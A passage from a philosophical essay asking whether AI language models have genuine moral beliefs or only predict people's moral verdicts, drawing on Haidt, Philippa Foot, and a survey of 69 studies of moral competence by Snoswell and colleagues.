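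The researchers selected the best human answers, which made the comparison harder for the models, and stronger models have appeared since. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the skills in the second experiment.

If moral competence in this sense were necessary for moral belief, many people would have fewer moral beliefs than we think. Some residents condemn the landlord only because they dislike the landlord's accent. Their grounds are bad, but they still believe that the landlord acts wrongly. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often insist that a harmless but disgusting act is wrong even after giving up every reason they had offered. We would call such a belief unjustified or stubborn, which presupposes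 that it is a belief. So morally relevant grounds are necessary only for good moral belief.

A much weaker demand may be a condition on belief itself. Philippa Foot asked in the 1950s whether someone could think it wrong to clasp one's hands three times in an hour, without any further explanation of why it mattered. She thought that we couldn't understand this as a moral view unless it had some connection with things such as harm, duty or respect. If Foot is right, a system whose use of "wrong" had no such connection would have no moral beliefs. But a system could have moral beliefs even if its connections were few, crude and mistaken, as the accent-hating resident's may be.

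A system that only predicts people's verdicts could pass many tests of competence. People condemn ordinary lies more than lies about surprise parties, and they don't care whether it is Tuesday, so accurate predictions of their verdicts will also vary with the kind of lie and not with the day. The harm to the families can lead a believer to conclude that the refusals are wrong, and it can lead a predictor to say "wrong" because it expects people to object. If asked for a reason, both can cite the harm, which did affect their answers.

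Snoswell and colleagues want a model's justifications to be the real grounds for its verdicts, and they want the model to treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. These requirements could separate a model that holds a verdict from one that only predicts it. A predictor that cited only the harm would leave out the estimate of what people would say, on which its verdict depended. Of the 69 studies of moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none examined whether the verdicts actually rested on those justifications.
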